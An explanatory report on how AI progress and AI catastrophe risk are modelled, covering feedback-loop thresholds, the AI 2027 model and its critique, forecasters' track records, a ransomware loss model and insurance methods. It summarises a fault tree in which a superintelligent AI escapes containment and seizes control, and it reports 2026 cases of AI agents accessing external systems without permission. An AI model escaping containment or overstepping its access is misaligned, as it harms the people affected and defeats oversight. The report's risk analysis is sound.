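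### Multiplying around the loop

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues worked out which combination of numbers determines whether progress feeds on itself. They describe each link in a feedback loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which the link's output rises when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities of all the links in a loop to get the loop's strength.

Two feedback loops matter most. In the first, better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find more improvements. Progress accelerates without new staff or chips if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

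Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.5. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the output of new improvements by 0.5%, the second loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The total is 0.9, so progress slows. If the output of new improvements rose by 0.7% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. Because the second loop's strength is a product, it is close to zero if either effect is close to zero.

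This generalizes the condition that α must be greater than β. In the version of Kwa's model where AI does all the research, the first loop has a strength of 1 − β and the second has a strength of α, so their total exceeds 1 exactly when α is greater than β.

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

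They estimated the first factor by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the factor is about 1. The third factor is about 6.5, because a unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute (a 2.7-fold increase) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

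1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear uplift. If the uplift has since reached 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. This is below 15%, so they conclude that progress was probably not yet self-sustaining. A gain of 15% per point would have raised the uplift to more than 9.

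The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. Using other estimates of algorithmic progress from the same paper, and keeping the growth of research inputs fixed, changes the threshold:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This may overstate the danger. The uplift of 4 is probably too high, and an uplift of 2 would give only 4% per point. Programmers' time is also only one input to research, and the inputs overall have probably been growing more than threefold a year since companies began running large numbers of AI coders. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first. The calibration helps show what to measure, but it can't rule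 out that the threshold is close or that Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR's later finding of doubled speed doesn't contradict this result. AI can speed up research a great deal while companies keep adding chips and staff, even if progress would fade without those additions.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Companies could reach the threshold for narrow capabilities and see little change in broad ones. An acceleration could also be brief. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. To include the loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips, a model would need five more elasticities, and there is little or no direct evidence for several of them.

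### Which data are missing, and which are not

The short series will grow slowly, since the leading companies release only a few major models a year. Saturated tests need harder tasks, which are expensive. To time a 40-hour task once, METR has to pay a professional for a week, and several people may fail before one succeeds.

The companies already have much of the private data, including training compute, research spending and the speed of their own teams. They could publish it with little downside, except that it might help their competitors. But even full disclosure would cover only a handful of companies, which use similar methods and hire many of the same people. Data from four companies that all expanded at once would provide much less information than four independent experiments.

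Other quantities cannot be measured yet. Nobody can measure how productive research is when AI does 99% of it until some company automates that much. Trials at today's level of automation could narrow the guesses, but modelers would still have to use their equations to extrapolate to levels that no laboratory has reached.

The data on compute are much better. Epoch AI publishes databases of chip sales, data centres and AI companies, and anyone can check some of the figures against company accounts. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in compute and investment help to predict AI progress, as do scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's compute and its performance. Cunningham and colleagues consider the link between compute and capability the best measured of their three factors, because it has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude when compute is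 plotted on a logarithmic scale.

This matters a great deal for models like Kwa's, in which most of the growth in research output comes from compute. A modeller can start such a simulation with good data on present compute, but future compute is less certain because it depends on money, electricity and politics. In the first three months of 2026, for example, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States after local opposition.

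## Testing AI progress models against the past

Modellers normally test a model with a hindcast, which checks whether it can reproduce past events. Climate researchers can also compare projections made as early as 1970 with what happened afterwards. The record for AI progress is much shorter, and the process that matters most in the models had barely begun before 2025. The best-known forecasters have moved their predicted dates by years at a time, sometimes because AI surprised them and sometimes because they rewrote their equations.

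### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, modellers would set the equations and parameters using only data up to a chosen date. They would then enter the compute and staff that AI companies actually had after that date, and check whether the model reproduces the progress the companies made. Using the actual inputs separates errors in the equations from errors in forecasting the inputs, much as climate researchers separate errors in modelling warming from errors in forecasting emissions. The model should also do better than a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extension of the earlier trend.

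Kwa wanted to run such a backtest on data from before 2026 but concluded that it probably isn't feasible. The model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

Kwa's equation for research output is hard to test against past data. If AI does a share f of the work, it multiplies research output by (1/(1 − f))^α. With f at 5%, that factor is 1.010 if α is 0.2 and 1.018 if α is 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. Telling the two values apart would require detecting a difference of less than 1% in research output, when estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from about threefold to tenfold. The choice of α matters much more at 90% automation, where the factors are 1.6 and 2.2. World3 had a similar problem, because fifty years of growth provided almost no evidence about the feedback loops that cause the collapse in its simulations.

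Researchers could still test other parts of a model, for instance by checking whether past growth in compute and staff accounts for past growth in algorithmic efficiency. But a model could pass that test and be badly wrong about the feedback loop.

### Curves that fit the same data

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon have to decide what kind of curve to draw. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours, about the longest METR can measure reliably, and the next doubling takes 4 months. On a steady exponential curve, every later doubling takes 4 months too. On a *superexponential* curve, the doublings get shorter. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the time for *n* doublings is

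4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

months. The two curves soon separate:

| Time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work) | 28 months | 21 months |
| 200,000 hours (about a century of work) | 54 months | 30 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

After one year, the first curve gives a horizon of 128 hours and the second about 167. METR's uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, so a year of new measurements would not show which curve is right. After two years, the horizons would be about 1,000 and 6,600 hours, a difference large enough to detect if METR had tasks long enough to measure them.

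Forecasters can also adjust the starting point and the first doubling time, which makes it even easier to fit different curves to the same data. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in mid-2025, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Using somewhat looser standards for which data points to count, titotal drew six curves, with predictions for superhuman programming ranging from less than a year away to never.

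The choice of curve has the same effect in a full simulation, so one parameter can move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. According to AI Futures Project, when Kokotajlo tried the steady curve in his own version of the model, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, to match recent AI systems, the date moved back to 2030.

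### The model behind AI 2027

The fullest public debate about a model of this kind is over *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the authors, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario rather than a middle estimate. The post said Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later dates.

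Alongside the story, the team published a simulation to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming at a leading AI company far faster and more cheaply than its staff. In the simpler of its two versions, the AI of early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which took 4.5 months to double for the first time. Eli Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Each gave about 40% probability to the horizon doubling at a steady rate and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

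titotal first criticized the second curve, which reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The 10% figure therefore mattered more than anything METR had measured, and the team had neither explained it nor allowed for uncertainty in it.

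Next, titotal ran the model backwards to 2022. The team had assumed that AI was already making research on algorithms about 10% faster, and that this speedup would grow as AI approached the superhuman coder. The same equation implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. This was a kind of hindcast that needed no new data. An outsider working in spare time found the contradiction with about 300 lines of published code. The team's "exponential" curve was also superexponential, because the model applied the growing speedup from AI to every curve. Neither curve fitted METR's past data well.

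The code and the text also differed. In the version the team preferred, the first step was to predict when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The text described an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. titotal at first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in one of the document's tables. A graph that the team had shared widely as its prediction did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%.

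Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for a superexponential curve and promised to explain the rest more clearly. They did not accept that the model was useless. They thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doubling times should eventually shorten. They also defended using judgement where data were missing, and said theirs was still the best model available.

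The team had a good case for using judgement. When titotal fitted the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve to the data, it came out at about 0.5, although reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. Leaving out a factor for lack of data also amounts to guessing that it has no effect. But the best available model can still be unreliable, and the objection raised by the nanosecond experiment is hard to answer. The team had put perhaps 5% as much effort into this model as into the story, and almost none of the story's many reviewers had looked at the model.

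Lifland released a revised version that summer. It treated the 10% as uncertain, let the acceleration start later and limited how much extra labour could speed up research. The median dates moved to 2029 and 2030, though the simulations still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

### Where five years came from

In December 2025 the team replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median, the April model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if doublings got shorter and September 2028 if they didn't. The new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the larger gap, of about five years:

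| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from the time horizon growing more slowly than the team had expected. The team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

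The second row partly corrects errors in the April model. The team did not realize it was assuming that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In Kwa's research equation, with β at 0.65, a one-off doubling of research output also doubles the growth rate at first, but discoveries get harder, and growth returns to its old rate once algorithms are 2.9 times as efficient. The April code also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder.

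Rewriting the model caused most of the five-year change in the date, which would have moved by about four years even if AI had progressed exactly as the team expected. Newspapers nevertheless treated the new date as news about AI. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article that relays one from The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and that progress was somewhat slower than predicted. Kokotajlo had indeed written that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

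### Earlier again

In April 2026, the team then moved its dates back towards the present. Kokotajlo changed his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Most of their reasons came from new measurements. METR had enlarged its set of tasks and tested new AI systems, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

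By August the team had become less confident in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the model's requirement for automated coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift. For uplift, they estimated how quickly uplift minus one was doubling and extended the trend. The forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

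METR's investigation of Anthropic then provided something close to a real test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's November estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

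A rough hand calculation applies the same test to Kwa's model. If AI did half of AI research in January 2026 and effective compute grew 13-fold a year, then with 1/v at 2.85, AI would do 66% of the research by October. With α at 0.2, this would make research 1.24 times as productive as without AI. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges, a 1/v of 1.5 and an α of 0.35, give 1.7. Comparing even this figure with METR's estimate makes the model look more accurate than it is, because METR estimated the speed of all progress, including the part that comes from more compute. Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions, so the model's underestimate isn't surprising.

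Human forecasters also expected less acceleration. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The test is inconclusive, however, because METR's range for the acceleration began at 1.3, and if the true speed-up from AI was that low, the models did reasonably well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR's report. Growth from 2023 to 2025, the period used for comparison, may have been unusually slow, and the index of test scores may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't determine the true speed-up from the redacted report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's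 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Lifland and colleagues made their new forecast by keeping the old model and discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs have a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This method calibrates the model on a single uncertain observation and relies on runs that the builders had considered very unlikely. If the observation contradicts the model because an equation is wrong, the remaining runs contain the wrong equation too. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. Simpler methods, such as extrapolating recent trends in uplift or automation linearly or exponentially, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their August model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

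### How other forecasts have done

In 2023, Davidson published a takeoff model that forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in about 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. According to AI Futures Project, the same equations with updated figures give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His inputs therefore proved wrong within about two years of publication. Testing his equations would require comparing the corrected forecast with the actual date of AGI, which is not yet known.

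AI Futures Project credits several early forecasters with a good record. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given 2028 as his median since about 2001. Their dates look better today than most of their contemporaries', but only in comparison with newer forecasts, not with the actual arrival of human-level AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, another of these forecasters, wrongly predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and he later changed the date to 2040.

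*AI 2027* included many smaller predictions for 2025, which its authors have since marked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July raised this to about 75%. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
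| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon, compared with a typical fast run of the April model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Time horizon, compared with the curve the team published | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows use the same measurements. AI kept pace with the model's curve but fell a third behind the mistaken graph. The overall score of 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and a plain average over individual predictions gives 75%. Still, the predictions were specific enough for anyone to check, and few other forecasters have made predictions that can be tested this way.

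But the scores for 2025 were a poor guide to 2026. In February, uplift (the speed-up from AI) was one of the measures furthest behind the story, which depends on it more than on any other measure. Nine months later, the same team calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the story.

Groups of forecasters have had mixed results too. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two. In larger surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so at least one of the two medians must have been far off.

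### Forecasts that can't be scored

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 assessment for RAND, point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Good results on short-term questions, such as AI systems' test scores next year, may not carry over to a vague question about the next decade. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' dates could not be told apart from those of non-experts.

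Sarma and colleagues also found few independent models, most of them built by one person or a small team. Other researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. The history of *AI 2027* suggests that such checks matter. The errors that titotal and the team itself later found were not subtle, and ordinary checking before publication might have caught several. RAND proposes that independent institutions challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with events, as climate researchers do.

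Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent, progress may speed up. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies planned around it because they feared falling behind, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast can also provoke people into preventing the outcome. US Vice President JD Vance mentioned *AI 2027* in an interview in May 2025, as HotNews.ro notes. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast, which assumes no slowdown, together with a call to pause or slow AI development. If governments took their advice, nobody would learn whether the prediction of 2027 was right, just as Britain's lockdown prevented a test of Imperial College's forecast of 510,000 deaths.

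### Counting independent models

Kwa claims that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it. This is more confident than RAND's assessment. His own model supports the claim to some extent, because it predicts 2032 without relying on METR's time horizon. He had to assume both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty to push the date beyond 2036.

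How much agreement between models is worth depends on how many mistakes they could share. If *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Five models with unrelated errors count as five. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1.25.

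Nobody has measured *ρ* for models of AI progress, but there are reasons to think it is high. Kwa took his parameter ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, and his compute path after 2030 roughly follows the one in the AI Futures Model. Davidson's model and *GATE* estimate the compute needed for AGI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they consider independent methods. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. People who answer surveys or bet on AI can also read the models, which may influence their forecasts.

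titotal, who endorses none of the six curves, gives a simple reason why most of them put superhuman coders within ten years. Whoever draws such a curve usually assumes that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is possible soon, and that the time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. Kwa's exception covers the first of these assumptions. By a wall he means roughly that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, that nobody finds a better architecture, and that AI companies run out of new ways to turn spending into better AI. Someone who expects all of this can accept every one of the models as a conditional projection and still expect a date well after 2036.

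## From AI capability to the size of a catastrophe

Models of AI progress forecast only capabilities, so even if Kwa's model is right and AI does 99% of AI research by 2032, nobody can calculate a death toll from that date. For a capability to lead to a catastrophe, someone has to misuse the AI or the AI has to malfunction, the safeguards have to fail, and the failure has to do great damage. Simulating each of these steps requires its own data.

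AI companies mostly publish scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scores are inputs to a risk model, which should output an amount of harm and its likelihood. The paper recommends that modellers write out every causal step between the danger and the harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Most existing work either writes out the steps or makes the estimates, but not both.

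### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the case in which an AI far more intelligent than people seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. In their tree, six conditions must all hold:

- AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed" AI that is able to start this process.
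- Containment fails, so the AI gains the power to dominate the world.
- People try to give the AI safe goals and fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The product is 1.6% if all six are 50%, and 26% if all six are 80%. Someone who is moderately more pessimistic about each condition therefore estimates a risk 17 times as high.

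Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They did add possible safeguards, with arrows to the events each would influence. For example, review boards could stop risky projects, and developers could build restrictions into an AI to confine it. Such a diagram helps people see where a safeguard would act and which early events to watch for. But choosing between safeguards or setting limits on risk requires numbers, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds analyses of catastrophic AI risk hard to use directly for either purpose.

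### A ransomware model, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did supply numbers, for nine kinds of cyberattack ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In the scenario they describe most fully, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public web software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The model has four factors:

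yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first used police reports, surveys and figures from security companies to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help.

To estimate the number of gangs, they started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of that smaller group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs still left get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

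They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A gang's working hours would allow about 150 a year, past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang needs to keep going suggested 400. They chose 200.

To succeed, an attack has to get through nine steps that can fail. The estimates run from 50% for getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines to 90% for collecting the data. Multiplied together, they give

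0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 6.4%

The damage comes to about $815,000. Recovery costs $650,000 of that, and the rest is the average ransom, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked whether this was plausible. It implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found believable. If every ransomware criminal brought in that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

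The check tests only the product of the factors, though, and the separate factors are less consistent with each other. The figure of 350 attempts came from assuming that 10% of attacks succeed, which makes 35 successes per gang each year. The finished model has 200 attempts and a success rate of 6.4%, or about 13 successes. Criminals don't publish their failures, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

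### Asking experts what AI would change

No known formula converts a test score into a number of gangs, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method, uses expert judgement to connect the two, as the nuclear industry does for some of its risks. In an earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts considered a group trying to develop and deploy malware, with a 25% chance of success without AI. They thought the AI of the time might raise that chance by 5 to 10%.

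For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two collections, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they estimated the value of each factor if criminals had an AI able to solve it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Then they discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

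With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round, which took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

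| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that can solve the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, but the published table gives the most likely loss to a hundredth of a cent, as $103,297,672.4354.

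The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Neither group was fully consistent. One human expert estimated one factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently having overlooked that level. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less. They also predicted that the AI of October 2025 would reduce losses from espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were too narrow to include the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

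The model also leaves out defenders' responses to the new attacks and limits on criminals' use of the AI, both of which would lower the losses. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the losses by the chance that criminals get past an AI company's safeguards. That factor should apply only to the losses that AI adds, because the criminals were attacking companies before they had it. If AI would raise losses from $100 million to $200 million and a quarter of the criminals get past the safeguards, the expected loss is $125 million.

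An economy can absorb all of these sums. In the largest of the nine scenarios for critical infrastructure, about a million customers lose electricity. Murray and colleagues say their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which people worried about AI catastrophes fear most.

### How often, times how bad

Insurers often use a *compound Poisson model* for losses that arrive at irregular times and vary in size. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take it as their starting point for AI. The total loss up to time t is

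X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of incidents so far and each Z is the damage from one of them. In the basic version, incidents arrive at random but at a steady average rate λ, and the size of each is independent of the others. The expected total is then λ × t × the average damage per incident.

The average is the difficulty. Suppose AI systems cause 20 damaging incidents in a year. Sixteen cost about $1 million each, three cost $10 million and one costs $100 million. Two analysts propose different distributions for the damage. Both assume that small losses are common and that each loss ten times as large is five times as rare, but the first thinks that no incident can cost more than $100 million:

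| Damage from one incident | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 80% |
| $10 million | 16% | 16% |
| $100 million | 4% | 3.2% |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0.64% |
| $10 billion | 0 | 0.128% |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0.0256% |
| $1 trillion | 0 | 0.0064% |
| **Average damage** | **$6.4 million** | **$114 million** |

With 20 incidents a year, the first analyst expects annual losses of $128 million and the second expects about $2.3 billion. Yet the year's record is only 1.25 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. More than half of the second analyst's expected loss comes from the trillion-dollar incident, which happens about once in 780 years at this rate.

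Collecting data on more small incidents would help to estimate the first three rows more precisely but would help little with the last three. Property insurers have a similar problem with the rarest storms, but they at least know how many houses stand on the coast and what it would cost to rebuild them.

A modeller who chooses a distribution for its simplicity can almost rule out catastrophes before looking at any data. Carpenter and colleagues mention the exponential distribution as one of the simplest choices. Under it, the chance that a loss is more than ten times the average is *e*^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that it is more than 20 times the average is about 1 in 500 million. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate average damage, and they acknowledge a related weakness in this method, which is that people find it hard to allow for very rare, very large losses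 when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the extremes separately.

The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful for AI. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one flaw could cause many incidents in the same week.

### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues think an even more basic problem than choosing the distribution is that nobody has imagined many of the possible disasters. They divide events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They warn against what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

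Their remedy is modelled on an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. No such attack has ever happened there, but insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers.

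Carpenter and colleagues propose an ongoing version for AI. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a group of insurance underwriters, who estimate its probability and cost while also tracking real events. The agency combines their answers into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next one. The writers and underwriters should work independently. The stories should describe what caused each event and what could have prevented it, because underwriters need those details to judge the probability. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm some fears, since a vague danger may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

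The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating the losses from a disaster, but not its probability. Insurers know where the buildings are and what they are worth, and physicists can calculate how far the caesium would drift. Underwriters can use each year's claims to correct their hurricane estimates, but nobody could correct their probabilities for an unprecedented AI disaster this way. It is also unclear how to add the stories up. A bomb on one corner at one moment is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in some city, so the agency would need to know what share of all such attacks each story represents. The process seems better suited to finding dangers that other models have missed than to producing a reliable total.

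### Borrowing from reactors and aircraft

Touzet and colleagues looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle their risks. All five combine two approaches. A *probabilistic* assessment estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm they would do. Under a *deterministic* requirement, the system must stay safe in a specified situation, however unlikely it is. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to survive the loss of its coolant.

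They recommend both for AI. In one arrangement they describe, AI companies model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits society set in advance. For the worst outcomes, they want guarantees as well as probabilities. This fits the example of the two analysts, because if nobody can estimate how likely a trillion-dollar incident is, the safest course is to make it impossible.

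But nobody yet knows how to give such guarantees for the AI systems that companies now build. Engineers design an aircraft part by part and know what each part is for, whereas developers train an AI on data and have only a limited understanding of why it behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. They credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in the safety of nuclear power and aviation, but those industries could also test their pumps and engines separately, and their fault trees relied on the results.

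### The incidents of 2026

In several cases that became public during 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without permission. No catastrophe followed, so it is natural to treat these cases as near misses. Astronomers use near misses to help estimate the risk from asteroids.

Astronomers can do this because geometry relates the number of near misses to the number of hits. If asteroids pass at random through a disc ten times as wide as Earth, about one in a hundred will hit Earth (a little more, since its gravity pulls them in). There is no such ratio for AI agents that enter another company's computers, and the share of these cases that would end in disaster could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

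Even the rate of near misses is hard to estimate. The public count covers only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. If there were four in a year, and they came independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 1 to 10 a year. But the rate probably isn't constant, because companies release new models, give agents more work and tighten safeguards after each incident. If agents did ten times as many tasks next year and the incidents doubled, the rate per task would have fallen by 80%. If better monitoring caught half the incidents instead of a quarter, the count would double with no change in how the agents behaved. Cases from tests also need a separate count from those in ordinary use, because testers may switch safeguards off.

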